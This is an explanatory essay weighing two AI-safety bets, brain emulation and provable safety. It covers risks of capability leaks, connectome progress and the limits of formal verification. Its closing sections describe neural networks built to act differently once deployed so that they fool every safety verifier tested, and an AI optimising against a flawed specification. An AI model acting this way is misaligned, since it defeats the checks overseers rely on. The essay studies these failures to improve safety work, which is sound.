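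Research on how neurons learn supports his distinction between short and long periods. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* says that the behaviour of neurons over milliseconds and seconds is well understood, but that the rules by which they change over hours and days are a critical uncertainty. To learn those rules, researchers would need to watch individual synapses, the junctions between neurons, in an intact brain over time. The microscopes that show enough detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can look only once. If a team got the rules slightly wrong, the emulated person might still be recognisable but learn and feel differently, like someone who has taken a drug for a long time.

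An emulation that lasts 30 seconds might still be useful. Benson-Tilsen lists a cheap, useful emulation that cannot learn as one way his argument could be wrong. One suggestion is to split a large problem among many copies, each of which works briefly on a small part and passes on its answer. But this requires dividing alignment research into pieces that a person can finish in half a minute, which may not be possible.

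### Animals first

Any sensible project would start with animals. Supporters see this as an advantage, because researchers could compare an emulated mouse with a real one and learn which details matter before emulating anything as intelligent as a person. They could also tell whether they were making progress, which is hard to do in alignment research. And an emulated mouse would be very unlikely to escape human control, however long it ran.

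Benson-Tilsen worries that while the project worked its way up to human brains, someone else could take the emulated mouse cortex, enlarge it many times and train it. If that produced nothing dangerous, they could try again with a monkey and then a chimpanzee. He finds it very hard to believe that an enlarged and trained chimpanzee brain could not exceed human intelligence. One supporter of emulation thought that a superintelligence grown from a chimpanzee would probably be better aligned than one made from a language model. Benson-Tilsen thinks this misses the point, because whoever took the emulation could use it as one ingredient in a system that otherwise had little in common with a chimpanzee. The animal stages would give the public some warning, but they would also give AI developers emulations to build on.

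### If AI companies are ahead anyway

Benson-Tilsen argues that leaks from emulation research could matter even though AI companies are already improving their systems quickly. The plan to rescue humanity with an emulation depends on brains having some decisive ability that AI still lacks. Otherwise, an emulated person would have no advantage over existing AI. A project close to success would therefore have put that ability into a computer for the first time, and AI companies would have a good reason to want it.

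This answer works against plans in which an emulated person outthinks every AI. It is weaker against plans to use emulations as trusted workers, who could be valuable even if AI were more capable. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives other reasons to doubt that second plan. It predicts that human emulation will take decades without help from AGI, so AGI will almost certainly come first, and that emulated workers will cost far more than either living people or AI.

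The memo concludes that emulation could matter mainly if governments agreed to halt AI development and the halt lasted long enough for emulation to catch up. But Benson-Tilsen thinks leaks would also matter during a halt. One of the hardest problems with a long halt is that people can keep discovering better algorithms with small computers or just by thinking, and regulators can't easily detect this. He regards emulation research as AGI research of this kind under another name. If he is right, its by-products could do serious damage during a long halt, which is also when emulation would help most.

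### Learning and drives

Byrnes agrees with Benson-Tilsen about projects that aim to emulate a complete human being, but objects to treating every partial result as the same kind of danger. He wants to know what each result is, what people could do with it, and what they could learn from it.

Byrnes's answer distinguishes two parts of the brain. He thinks the cortex runs one large learning algorithm that is roughly the same throughout. Anyone who understood it well enough to run something similar on a computer could build a powerful AI, so he would leave that algorithm alone. He describes the circuits behind innate human drives, by contrast, as a tangle of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own function, such as tracking loneliness. Some of these groups are in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain.

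Understanding these drives could help with alignment. Byrnes reasons that since people can be kind, a sufficiently human-like AGI could be kind too, if its designers knew what makes people that way. Research on drives also passes his test for what to publish, because people can build AGI without it. This research would help much less if AGI worked nothing like a brain.

Byrnes says neuroscientists describe about ten of these groups of neurons in detail each year. At that rate, describing a few thousand would take centuries. He therefore wants a connectome, a map of the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. It would help researchers choose which groups to study, though it would not identify which cells produce compassion.

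A map of the whole brain would include the cortex as well. Byrnes gives several reasons why this wouldn't reveal much about how the cortex learns:

- A connectome is a snapshot. It might record what an animal knows, but it doesn't show how the animal came to know it, and language models are already very good at using existing knowledge.
- Neuroscientists have published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, and small studies have already measured many of the patterns that a complete map would show again.
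- Simulating a brain from a map without understanding it would take an impractical amount of computing power.

He accepts that there is some chance of speeding up AI, but thinks it low enough to be worth taking.

Benson-Tilsen is less sure. He thinks publishing a connectome, a map of the brain's neural connections, would probably make partial emulations significantly easier to build, and he doubts that alignment researchers would learn much from it. But he says connectomics is not his main target, and he doesn't know whether a connectome project would contribute to AI. He is much more confident that the goal of human emulation is dangerous than that any single method is, because a team that produced a true human emulation must have had the dangerous knowledge some time before, whatever that knowledge turns out to be.

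The two positions are therefore closer than they look. Benson-Tilsen claims that emulation research does harm until it is nearly complete, but this applies to projects that pursue every part of the brain. A project that studied only human drives would not have to make the same discoveries, though it might come too late. Byrnes imagines a basic human connectome in about 2040, or in 2050 or later if money is short, and researchers would then need years to make use of it.

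*Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that the neuroscience behind emulation might be useful long before emulation itself is, for instance by enabling fast connections between brains and computers that help with alignment. Benson-Tilsen also assumes that early results would be useful, but reaches a less hopeful conclusion.

### How much sooner AI might arrive

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* has an appendix, which the memo credits to the language model Claude, that estimates how much sooner AI would arrive if emulation research received an extra $100 million. The appendix multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress (estimated at 3%) by the extra money as a fraction of annual world spending on the relevant neuroscience (estimated at 7%).

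0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

Lower and higher guesses for the two fractions give results from 0.2 to 4 days. The 3% is a judgement that takes into account how rarely neuroscience has contributed to recent AI methods and how little money goes to this kind of neuroscience compared with AI.

If this is right, a single grant of that size would do hardly any harm through leaks. At the same rate, a project a hundred times as large would bring AI forward by about 80 days. But Benson-Tilsen is worried about a project that gets close to emulating a person, not about the average dollar spent on neuroscience, and no project has come close enough to show how useful its results would be to AI developers. The appendix also considers a sudden discovery. If there were a 20% chance per decade of a neuroscience breakthrough that brought AI forward by five years, the expected gain would be one year per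 decade. Neuroscience's share would then be 10%, which the memo calls generous.

### When a push for emulation would pay

Whether a serious push for emulation would reduce the total risk depends on how likely it is to reach a faithful emulation before somebody builds neuromorphic AI. An example with invented numbers shows how the quantities fit together. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is:

- 30% if nobody pushes for emulation (the default risk);
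- 40% if the push leads to neuromorphic AI first;
- 5% from the arrival of emulations, if they come first;
- 10% from the more capable AI that follows them, which is lower than the default because emulated researchers have helped to align it.

If emulation comes first, the world has to survive both transitions. The chance of this is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, so the combined risk is 14.5%. Let *p* be the probability that the push produces a faithful emulation first, and assume for now that it otherwise produces neuromorphic AI. The risk in percentage points is then:

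risk with the push = 14.5 × *p* + 40 × (1 − *p*)

This equals the default risk of 30% when:

*p* = (neuromorphic risk − default risk) ÷ (neuromorphic risk − combined emulation risk) = (40 − 30) ÷ (40 − 14.5) ≈ 39%

The push reduces total risk only if *p* is higher than this. The table shows how this break-even probability changes when one of the four inputs is five percentage points lower or higher and the others stay the same.

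| Input | Starting value | Break-even with input 5 points lower | Break-even with input 5 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default risk | 30% | 59% | 20% |
| Risk if neuromorphic AI comes first | 40% | 24% | 49% |
| Risk from the arrival of emulations | 5% | 33% | 48% |
| Risk from later AI | 10% | 33% | 48% |

The default risk has the largest effect, followed by the risk from neuromorphic AI. These two matter mainly because of the gap between them. If neuromorphic AI raised the risk by only one point, from 30% to 31%, a 6% chance of emulation coming first would be enough. If it were no more dangerous than the AI people would have built anyway, any chance would be enough.

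This is why pessimism about AI can make emulation look attractive. Someone who put the default risk at 90% and the neuromorphic risk at 95%, with the other figures unchanged, would also need only about a 6% chance of success. Benson-Tilsen is very pessimistic about AGI but still opposes the research, because he thinks a project is far more likely to stall partway than to finish. He also thinks AGI may be more than 20 years away and that people could delay it further. Any estimate of the default risk has to account for what people would do with that time, such as raising human intelligence.

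The 39% also depends on the push always leading to one of the two outcomes. It would probably often lead to neither, because someone would build AGI in another way first, and the risk would then stay close to 30%. Getting emulation first lowers the risk by 15.5 points, while getting neuromorphic AI first raises it by 10. The push therefore reduces the overall risk if emulation first is at least 0.65 times as likely as neuromorphic AI first, however often neither happens. If the push changed nothing nine times out of ten, about a 4% chance of emulation first would offset a 6% chance of neuromorphic AI first.

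No one has a good estimate of that ratio. It depends largely on how much time passes between the first useful fragments and a complete emulation, and on how quickly AI developers could build something with the fragments. If the gap is decades, as Benson-Tilsen's picture of slow, uneven progress suggests, developers would have plenty of time. Scanning first would help if it shortened the gap, and studying drives, as Byrnes prefers, would help if it kept the learning algorithm out of the fragments.

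## What current brain research shows about that risk

Benson-Tilsen's argument implies that programmers will have useful pieces of a brain well before they have a faithful copy, and that AI developers will then use those pieces. There is now some evidence on both predictions, because neuroscientists have been modelling animal brains for decades and a few groups have started building AI from brain wiring.

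### How far emulation has got

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. An emulation gives the same outputs as a brain for the same internal reasons, while a simulation can give them by any means. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer's style well but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. The report also rated existing brain models on ten features, and none did well on all of them.

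The table, mostly from the same survey, shows how much wiring researchers have mapped in each animal, how much activity they have recorded, and how advanced their best models are.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Single-neuron activity recorded | Most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Complete, in about ten animals | About half the neurons, for minutes | Crawling and simple sensing |
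| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, checking under way | About 80% of the brain | Single circuits, such as eye control |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete, in both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons | Feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | Up to a million neurons, about 1% | A column of 50,000 neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | About a millionth of the brain, mostly unchecked | Tiny areas, in patients | 86 billion simplified neurons with guessed wiring |

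Biologists published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, but nobody has emulated the worm yet. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on the problem, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information. A 2023 experiment by Randi and colleagues supports his conclusion. They used light to switch on individual neurons in the worm's head and recorded how other neurons responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, because worm neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with.

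Some of the difficulty is specific to worms. Schons points out in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a crawling worm twists so much that no current algorithm can track all its neurons. Zebrafish larvae are easier to record. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one larva while it performed behavioural tasks, then scanned the same animal's brain to map the wiring. Having both kinds of data from one animal is rare, and this dataset has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

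The best brain maps are of fruit flies. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced in *A connectomics milestone* a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map so far. It contains more than 166,000 neurons (Januszewski and Jain, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*).

### What researchers measured and what they trained

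The fly model closest to a plain copy came from Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley in 2024. They took the whole brain's wiring from a map, including how many synapses join each pair of neurons and whether each connection excites or inhibits. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and adjusted only one number, the strength per synapse. When they fed simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, much as it does in real flies. But Schons notes that most of the virtual brain was silent during the test and the model cannot fly, court or learn.

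Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) relied more on training. They modelled 64 types of neuron that flies use to see motion. They took the wiring from a map, but nobody had measured how quickly each type responds, how active it is at rest, or how strongly one type affects another. That left 734 unknown numbers, which the team set by using deep learning to train the network to estimate motion in video clips. They didn't train it on any recordings from flies, but its neurons still behaved like real ones in comparisons with 26 earlier studies.

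The researchers trained 50 versions of the model from different starting points, and the versions did not all settle on the same solution. Those that did the task best tended to match real flies best. This is some evidence against Benson-Tilsen's expectation that training to fill gaps makes a model more capable without making it more faithful. But the wiring was known and there were only 734 gaps. A human emulation would have vastly more gaps and less measured structure to constrain them, so training would have more ways to produce an unfaithful model that performs well.

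Cowley and colleagues (2024) filmed male flies courting females, and in some of the males they silenced one type of visual neuron at a time. They then trained a network to predict each male's behaviour from what he could see, with one artificial unit for each neuron type. For males with a silenced type, they switched off the matching unit during training. The units came to respond somewhat like the real neurons, and the results suggested that flies use combinations of these types to guide courtship, rather than one type for each action. The model matches units to neuron types, but it did not copy the fly's wiring and contains little of the machinery that connects the neurons.

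The MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. It had first recorded many of those neurons while the mouse watched videos. People are still checking the map. In a companion study, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on recordings from several mice to predict how neurons would respond to new videos. The network predicted these responses well, and could also predict some of the anatomy of the mapped neurons. Its parameters all came from training rather than from the map, so in Zanichelli and colleagues' terms it is a simulation.

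Partial results have therefore come first, as Benson-Tilsen predicted. They have helped neuroscientists, who can use them to choose their next experiment. It's much harder to see how an AI company would use results about a fly's feeding reflex or a forecast of mouse brain activity.

### The remaining distance to a human brain

Mapping the wiring has the clearest route forward. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent zebrafish work costs about $100 per neuron. Mouse neurons are larger and more branched, and Schons estimates that checking the map alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. For a complete map to cost around a billion dollars, the price would have to fall to $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human.

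In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes five years and cost $200–300 million. Having people correct the computer's mistakes in tracing neurons would cost another $7–21 billion. A human brain has over 2,000 times the volume, so imaging it at the same speed would take more than 200,000 microscope-years. The raw images of a human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives.

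These costs are falling quickly. PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing system from Google, cuts human checking about 80-fold, which would lower the Wellcome estimate for that step to roughly $90–260 million. Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue with a gel until synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. It also shows which proteins are present, which electron microscopes mostly can't. Schons thinks these methods could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. The McGovern Institute reports an estimate of 10 to 15 years. Schons estimates that a first human map would cost about $100 billion, scaling up from the mouse at current equipment prices.

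Brain activity is much harder to measure than wiring because the animal has to be alive. Electrodes damage the tissue they pass through, and microscopes can't see far into it. The best optical recordings follow a million neurons about 20 times a second, which gives 20 million measurements a second. Schons calculates that a whole human brain would need 17.2 trillion a second, about 860,000 times as many. He and his co-authors expect that recording every neuron individually in a mammal's brain will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future.

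Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to learn how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, using small animals in which researchers can measure everything. Modellers would then apply those rules to maps of larger brains. If this worked, it would reduce the guesswork in a human emulation. It would also give anyone with a map of a piece of brain a general method for simulating it, which is close to what Benson-Tilsen fears.

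Computing power is a smaller obstacle. In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120th of real speed. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. Schons thinks 20,000 processors could hold a simple human-scale model. Large AI companies own many more than that, so the hardware would already be available if someone found out how to set the parameters.

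### Ideas that have passed from neuroscience to AI

Neuroscience has given AI a few important ideas. The artificial neuron, a crude model of a real one, dates from the 1940s. Convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision in the 2010s, go back to recordings that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel made in cats around 1960. They found that some cells respond to an edge in one small part of the visual field, while others respond to the same edge over a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network on this plan in 1980, and Yann LeCun trained a practical version in 1989.

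Other examples are weaker. DeepMind's 2015 Atari-playing program stored its experiences and learned from them again later. Its designers compared this to how the hippocampus replays recent events, but Long-Ji Lin had described the technique in 1992 as a way to speed up learning. Temporal difference learning, in which a system updates its predictions of reward step by step, drew on the psychology of animal learning, and neuroscientists found dopamine signals that fit it only years later. Today's language models depend on backpropagation and the transformer, which owe little or nothing to measurements of brains.

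Researchers disagree about how much AI has learned from the brain. Demis Hassabis, who has a doctorate in neuroscience and runs DeepMind, argued with colleagues in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that the brain had been a valuable guide and would be again. Samuel Gershman, a Harvard psychologist, argues in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024) that ideas have mostly gone from AI to neuroscience. He notes that even convolutional networks apply one set of weights at every point of an image, which real neurons have no known way to do. The animal-brain studies of 2024 and 2025 fit his view, since they used deep learning to understand brains and AI to trace neurons.

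The convolutional network is the best precedent for a leak, but it doesn't much resemble the leak Benson-Tilsen describes. Hubel and Wiesel's discovery was useful because it reduced to a principle that could be explained in a few sentences. Engineers ignored nearly everything else about the cat's brain and didn't need a wiring diagram or an accurate model of a neuron. A practical program came about thirty years after the recordings. So a valuable insight could leak from an emulation project long before the project emulated anything, but an ordinary neuroscience laboratory could just as well find the same insight.

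### AI built from fly wiring

A few researchers now build brain maps directly into AI systems. In *Biological Processing Units*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025) used the complete wiring of a fruit fly larva's brain, about 3,000 neurons, as the fixed middle of a network and trained only the parts that carried information in and out. The network recognised handwritten digits with 98% accuracy and sorted small colour photographs into ten categories with 58% accuracy, better than simple networks of the same size. Far larger conventional vision systems score over 99% on the photograph test.

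They took no learning rule from the fly, which fits Byrnes's view that a map reveals little about how a brain learns. However, some of the work had commercial backing. Three of the seven authors listed an affiliation with the company Pomegranate Intelligence, and the paper recommends moving to "larger and more intelligent connectomes".

More work of this kind appeared in October 2026. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) presents FlyVision, a network whose reusable core is based on the fly's visual wiring, with separate input and output layers for each task. Its designers say the fly models, including the motion network of Lappalainen and colleagues, prompted them to ask whether the same wiring would be useful for tasks flies never face. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) uses the wiring of the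 whole brain.

These are attempts at the kind of transfer Benson-Tilsen predicts, and a reader can trace them from a public map to an AI design. But a network with fly wiring might do well because it is sparse, or because a few of its neurons have very many connections. One way to test this is to shuffle the connections and see whether performance drops. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) makes this kind of comparison, using randomised versions of the fly's wiring. If the advantage survives shuffling, an engineer could get it from a statistical summary of the wiring, without the map.

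### Companies looking for the brain's algorithms

Companies have looked for AI methods in the brain before. Jeff Hawkins founded Numenta in 2005 to work out how the cortex computes and build machines on the same principles. Vicarious, founded in 2010 with a similar aim, raised money from Jeff Bezos and other technology investors. In 2017 it published a brain-inspired system that could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots. A robotics company owned by Alphabet bought most of Vicarious in 2022. Neither Numenta nor Vicarious produced a method that large language models rely on.

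Flourish is a larger attempt. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in April that Thomas Reardon, who led the work on Meta's Neural Band, a wristband controller, was raising money for the company to develop energy-efficient AI. The report relied on unnamed sources and cautioned that the terms might change. It named Lux Capital, where Reardon is a venture partner, and Google Ventures as major investors. In June, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026) put the amount at $500 million. That figure comes from a press report, so it is less certain than a company announcement would be.

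One of Flourish's neuroscientists has said that the company wants to collect brain data at several scales to help discover the brain's "core algorithm". The company is good evidence that some investors would pay for such an algorithm, but it hasn't yet shown that one exists. If the $500 million figure is right, it is five times what Schons thinks it would cost to emulate a brain of under a million neurons. A company with that much money might not need leaks from an emulation project, in which case the project itself would add less to the danger.

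### What would count as a leak

Convincing evidence that emulation research had leaked into AI development would require a capable AI system built with a brain map, neuron model or method from that research. The system would have to perform worse without that contribution and outperform the best ordinary design given the same data and computing power. A small network that beats another small network wouldn't be enough, because many designs lose their advantage at scale. Even if a system passed both tests, its designers might soon have found the same thing on their own.

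The fly networks pass at most the first part of this test. No leading AI model is publicly known to have improved because of a connectome or a detailed model of neurons, but this is limited reassurance because AI companies no longer publish much about how they build their best systems. More importantly, no project is yet close to a human emulation, the stage at which Benson-Tilsen expects serious leaks. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

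It would also be hard to decide which field to blame. Most of the people who mapped the fly's brain wanted to understand flies, and they would probably have mapped it even if nobody had proposed emulating a human. An engineer who uses their map has benefited from neuroscience in general. For a funder deciding whether to support emulation, the only relevant harm is what the extra money would add.

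### Emulation timetables and AI

In a 2026 essay, Schons thinks a good emulation of an insect or larval fish brain is possible between 2029 and 2034. If that works, he guesses that a first convincing mouse emulation would cost a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could be off by a factor of ten, and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years.

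Even on Schons's optimistic dates, AI developers would have 13 to 20 years to experiment with copies of animal brains between the first small emulation and the first human one. The wait for an emulation that could help with alignment may be even longer, because he expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people rather than copy one person whose character others already knew and trusted.

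AI is advancing much faster than this. In late 2026, companies release new flagship models every few months, and some companies plan to automate AI research within a few years. AI could speed up emulation too, as it already has with neuron tracing. But Schons doubts this will shorten the whole schedule by much, because people still have to cut, stain and image tissue, and the chemistry limits how fast they can do it. He took up the subject mainly because he hoped emulation would make AI safer, and says AI's progress has left him less sure of that.

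If AGI arrives in the 2030s, a human brain emulation will almost certainly come too late to help, but fly and fish emulations may be ready in time for AI developers to try them. These emulations would add to the danger only if such small brains contain something that AI companies need and don't already have. The experiments with fly wiring are the first direct search for it, and so far they have produced small networks that do simple tasks.

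## What a proof of AI safety covers and what it leaves out

Provable safety, the second of the three bets, could do harm mainly by making people too confident that an AI is safe. A proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its premises, and the premises of a safety proof include a specification and a world model that people have to write.

For decades, engineers have used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program or device meets a written specification. Their experience shows where the premises of such proofs tend to fail, though most of it comes from software far simpler than an AI acting in the physical world.

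### How a guarantee is built

In the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, the safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The world model predicts the effects of a given output from the AI. The verifier certifies that the output meets the specification, provided the world behaves as the model predicts. The AI can remain a black box because the guarantee covers only what it does.

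One of their examples is an AI that screens orders for DNA. Laboratories use synthesis machines to build DNA from a typed sequence. The same machine could help make a medicine or a virus. Suppose a laboratory lets an AI design treatments and send the sequences to its machine through a gatekeeper, a program that passes on an order only if it comes with a valid proof of safety.

The engineers would begin with the specification. "Refuse anything that someone could use to make a pathogen or a poison" is easy to write in English but very hard in mathematics. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would capture everything people want in every situation. Level 3 has hand-written rules for a few simple properties. Level 4 has logical rules that rely on neural networks to recognise things nobody can define precisely. At every level, the AI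 must be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep pushing for more.

Next they need a world model that connects DNA sequences to illness. A simulator trained on data, whose workings nobody can read, would be at level 1 of 5. At level 3, experts have checked every cause and effect in the model, and at level 4 someone has derived the model from the laws of physics. Even perfect knowledge of physics would not settle whether a molecule is poisonous, since that also depends on facts about human cells. When nobody knows how likely something is, the model can list possibilities without assigning probabilities, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe under every one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way.

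The verifier then searches for a proof that a particular order has, say, at most a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the specification. Finding the proof may take a powerful AI, but a few hundred lines of code are enough to check it. Verifiers are rated on a scale from 0 to 10. Ordinary testing is near the bottom, and only the top three levels give a strong guarantee. At level 8, the verifier can stop at any time and report how much it has not yet covered. At level 9, the true chance of failure is never higher than the reported one. At level 10, the proof is also short enough for people to read.

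After the gatekeeper approves an order, a monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted, and the system shuts down if they differ. A DNA machine is easy to stop, but a self-driving car can't just switch off on a motorway, so it would need a simpler backup controller to bring it to a halt.

### A bound on the total risk

The one-in-a-million figure applies only if every premise holds. Harm can happen in two ways: the premises hold and the rare event occurs anyway, or at least one premise is false. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are related. This gives a simple limit:

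chance of harm ≤ certified figure + chance the world model is wrong + chance the specification is wrong + chance the checker or implementation is wrong

The table applies it to a year's use of the DNA machine, with invented numbers.

| Source of harm | Example | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The risk the certificate allows for | A rare event that the model includes | 0.0001% |
| World model | A protein gets into human cells by a route biologists have not discovered | 2% |
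| Specification | The definition of harm leaves out crop diseases | 3% |
| Checker or implementation | The machine builds a different sequence from the one it received | 0.5% |

The total is about 5.5%, or 55,000 times the figure on the certificate. A better proof that certified one in a billion would still leave the total at about 5.5%, whereas halving the chance of a bad specification would lower it to 4%.

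The real risk could be much lower than 5.5%, because a mistake in the model does not always cause harm. If one mistake in ten did, the risk would be about 0.55%. That is still far above the certified figure, but it might be lower than the risk from an unverified system. A proof may therefore still be useful, even though the certified figure is not the chance of harm.

Errors in the world model also build up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε. A system that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. If ε is one in 1,000, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. Keeping the bound at 99% for 1,000 steps would require an ε of about one in 100,000.

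*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests approving a system for a limited period and shutting it down if nobody can verify it again. Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, describes another option in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. An advanced controller runs the system only while a simpler, trusted controller could still return it to safety, so the verifier only has to check a couple of steps ahead. This suits a power grid better than DNA synthesis, because nobody can reliably recall a pathogen after it has escaped.

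The chances in the table may also change. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure which tracks harm well in normal conditions can stop doing so once an AI optimises against it. A specification that is wrong about very few of the orders human scientists place might be wrong about many more of the orders a capable AI chooses, because the AI searches through far more possibilities and may settle on ones the specification's makers overlooked.

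### Bugs in verified software

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three formally verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several computers so that the service survives if one crashes. Such software is notoriously hard to get right. The team read the code, tested the systems with lost and duplicated network messages, and checked whether bugs found in one system also appeared in the others.

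They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the thin layer of code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk, and nine of those made servers crash or hang. For example, when Verdi saved a snapshot of its data, it erased the old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Another bug crashed code that Verdi's tools had generated from a verified program. When the code had too many missing entries to process, it ran out of memory for nested function calls, a limit the proof did not consider.

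Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code so that a repeated request would run twice, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers didn't regard this as a bug, because they understood the standard term for their guarantee differently. Since experts can disagree about what a technical term in their own field means, people writing a specification of "harm" are likely to disagree much more.

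The other three bugs were in the verification tools. In one case, the program that proves theorems could crash without the surrounding tool detecting it. The tool would then approve any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. The version of IronFleet that users downloaded contained mismatched files that caused this crash, though the part that reasons about proofs was not at fault.

The same study also gives good evidence for verification. Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for mistakes in how the three verified systems carried out their protocols, the rules by which the computers agree with one another, and found none. In one year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are larger, do more and have far more users. But they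 say verified parts should be more reliable, because a bug gets through only if the programmer makes a mistake and a matching fault in the specification or verifier hides it. They found no bugs in the connecting layer of IronFleet, the system with the least unverified code.

Compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, show a similar pattern. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and looked for differences in the results. Fonseca and colleagues report that Yang's team tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Those 11 bugs were in parts that the proof did not cover. Yang's team found none in CompCert's verified optimisation stages, though every other compiler they tested had bugs in its optimisation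 stages. They also tested a later version of CompCert for about six years of processor time and did not get it to produce wrong code.

Formally verified software has also withstood deliberate attack. HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, used formal methods to rebuild the software of drones and other vehicles. In a 2015 test, professional hackers had six weeks and access to part of an unmanned helicopter's computer system, but failed to break into the rest. They had easily taken over the original version.

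### Attacks outside the proof

An attacker can break a system even if everything proven about it is true. Most Wi-Fi networks have relied on a security standard called WPA2. When a device joins such a network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a new encryption key. In 2005 researchers proved that this exchange keeps the key secret and that outsiders can't forge the messages.

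In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published an attack called KRACK. The device installs the key after the third message and starts a counter that keeps it from encrypting two pieces of data in the same way. If the router gets no reply, it sends the third message again. An attacker who blocks the reply can therefore make the device reinstall the key and restart the counter. The device then encrypts new data in the same way as earlier data, and the attacker can use the repetition to decrypt data.

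The 2005 proof remains correct because the attacker never learns the key, but it did not cover how often a device installs the key. In 2020 Cas Cremers and colleagues proved a repaired version secure, using a more detailed model that included the counters and key installation. The new proof rules out the known attack, but researchers knew to include those details only because someone had already found the attack.

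Hardware can also undermine a proof about software. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the machines that ran them. For example, a proof about a program normally assumes that memory keeps whatever the program stored there, but rapid, repeated access to one row of cells in a memory chip can change the data in neighboring rows.

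### When the verifier and the network calculate differently

Some researchers try to verify neural networks directly. A common goal is to prove that no small change to an image, such as altering the brightness of a few pixels, will make a network classify it differently. Many verifiers treat the network's calculations as exact, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds almost every result.

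Kai Jia and Martin Rinard, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned this into an attack in work they first released in 2020. They adjusted an image until a verifier could only just certify it, then searched for tiny changes that, combined with rounding errors, would make the network misclassify it. They found such changes, although the verifier had ruled them out. They also designed networks that made a second type of verifier give wrong answers.

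In 2025 Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity showed that allowing for rounding may not be enough to make a verifier reliable. A verifier can correctly bound what a network would output with exact arithmetic and still be wrong about the network people use, because that network's output depends on the computer's precision and the order in which it adds numbers. They built networks that detected these differences and changed their behaviour once deployed, and every verifier they tested missed the change. They designed these networks to deceive, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary networks cause wrong certificates. But anyone who relies on a certificate for protection against a deceptive AI or a dishonest developer has to consider that the network may have been built to fool the verifier.

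Verifiers also can't handle networks anywhere near the size of today's leading models. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues report that the networks in the field's main competition have between a few hundred and a few million parameters, while large language models can have hundreds of billions. Little of the research covers transformers. Researchers also usually verify a network on its own, without the data processing and other software around it, though Fonseca and colleagues' results suggest that many of the faults would be in those surrounding parts.

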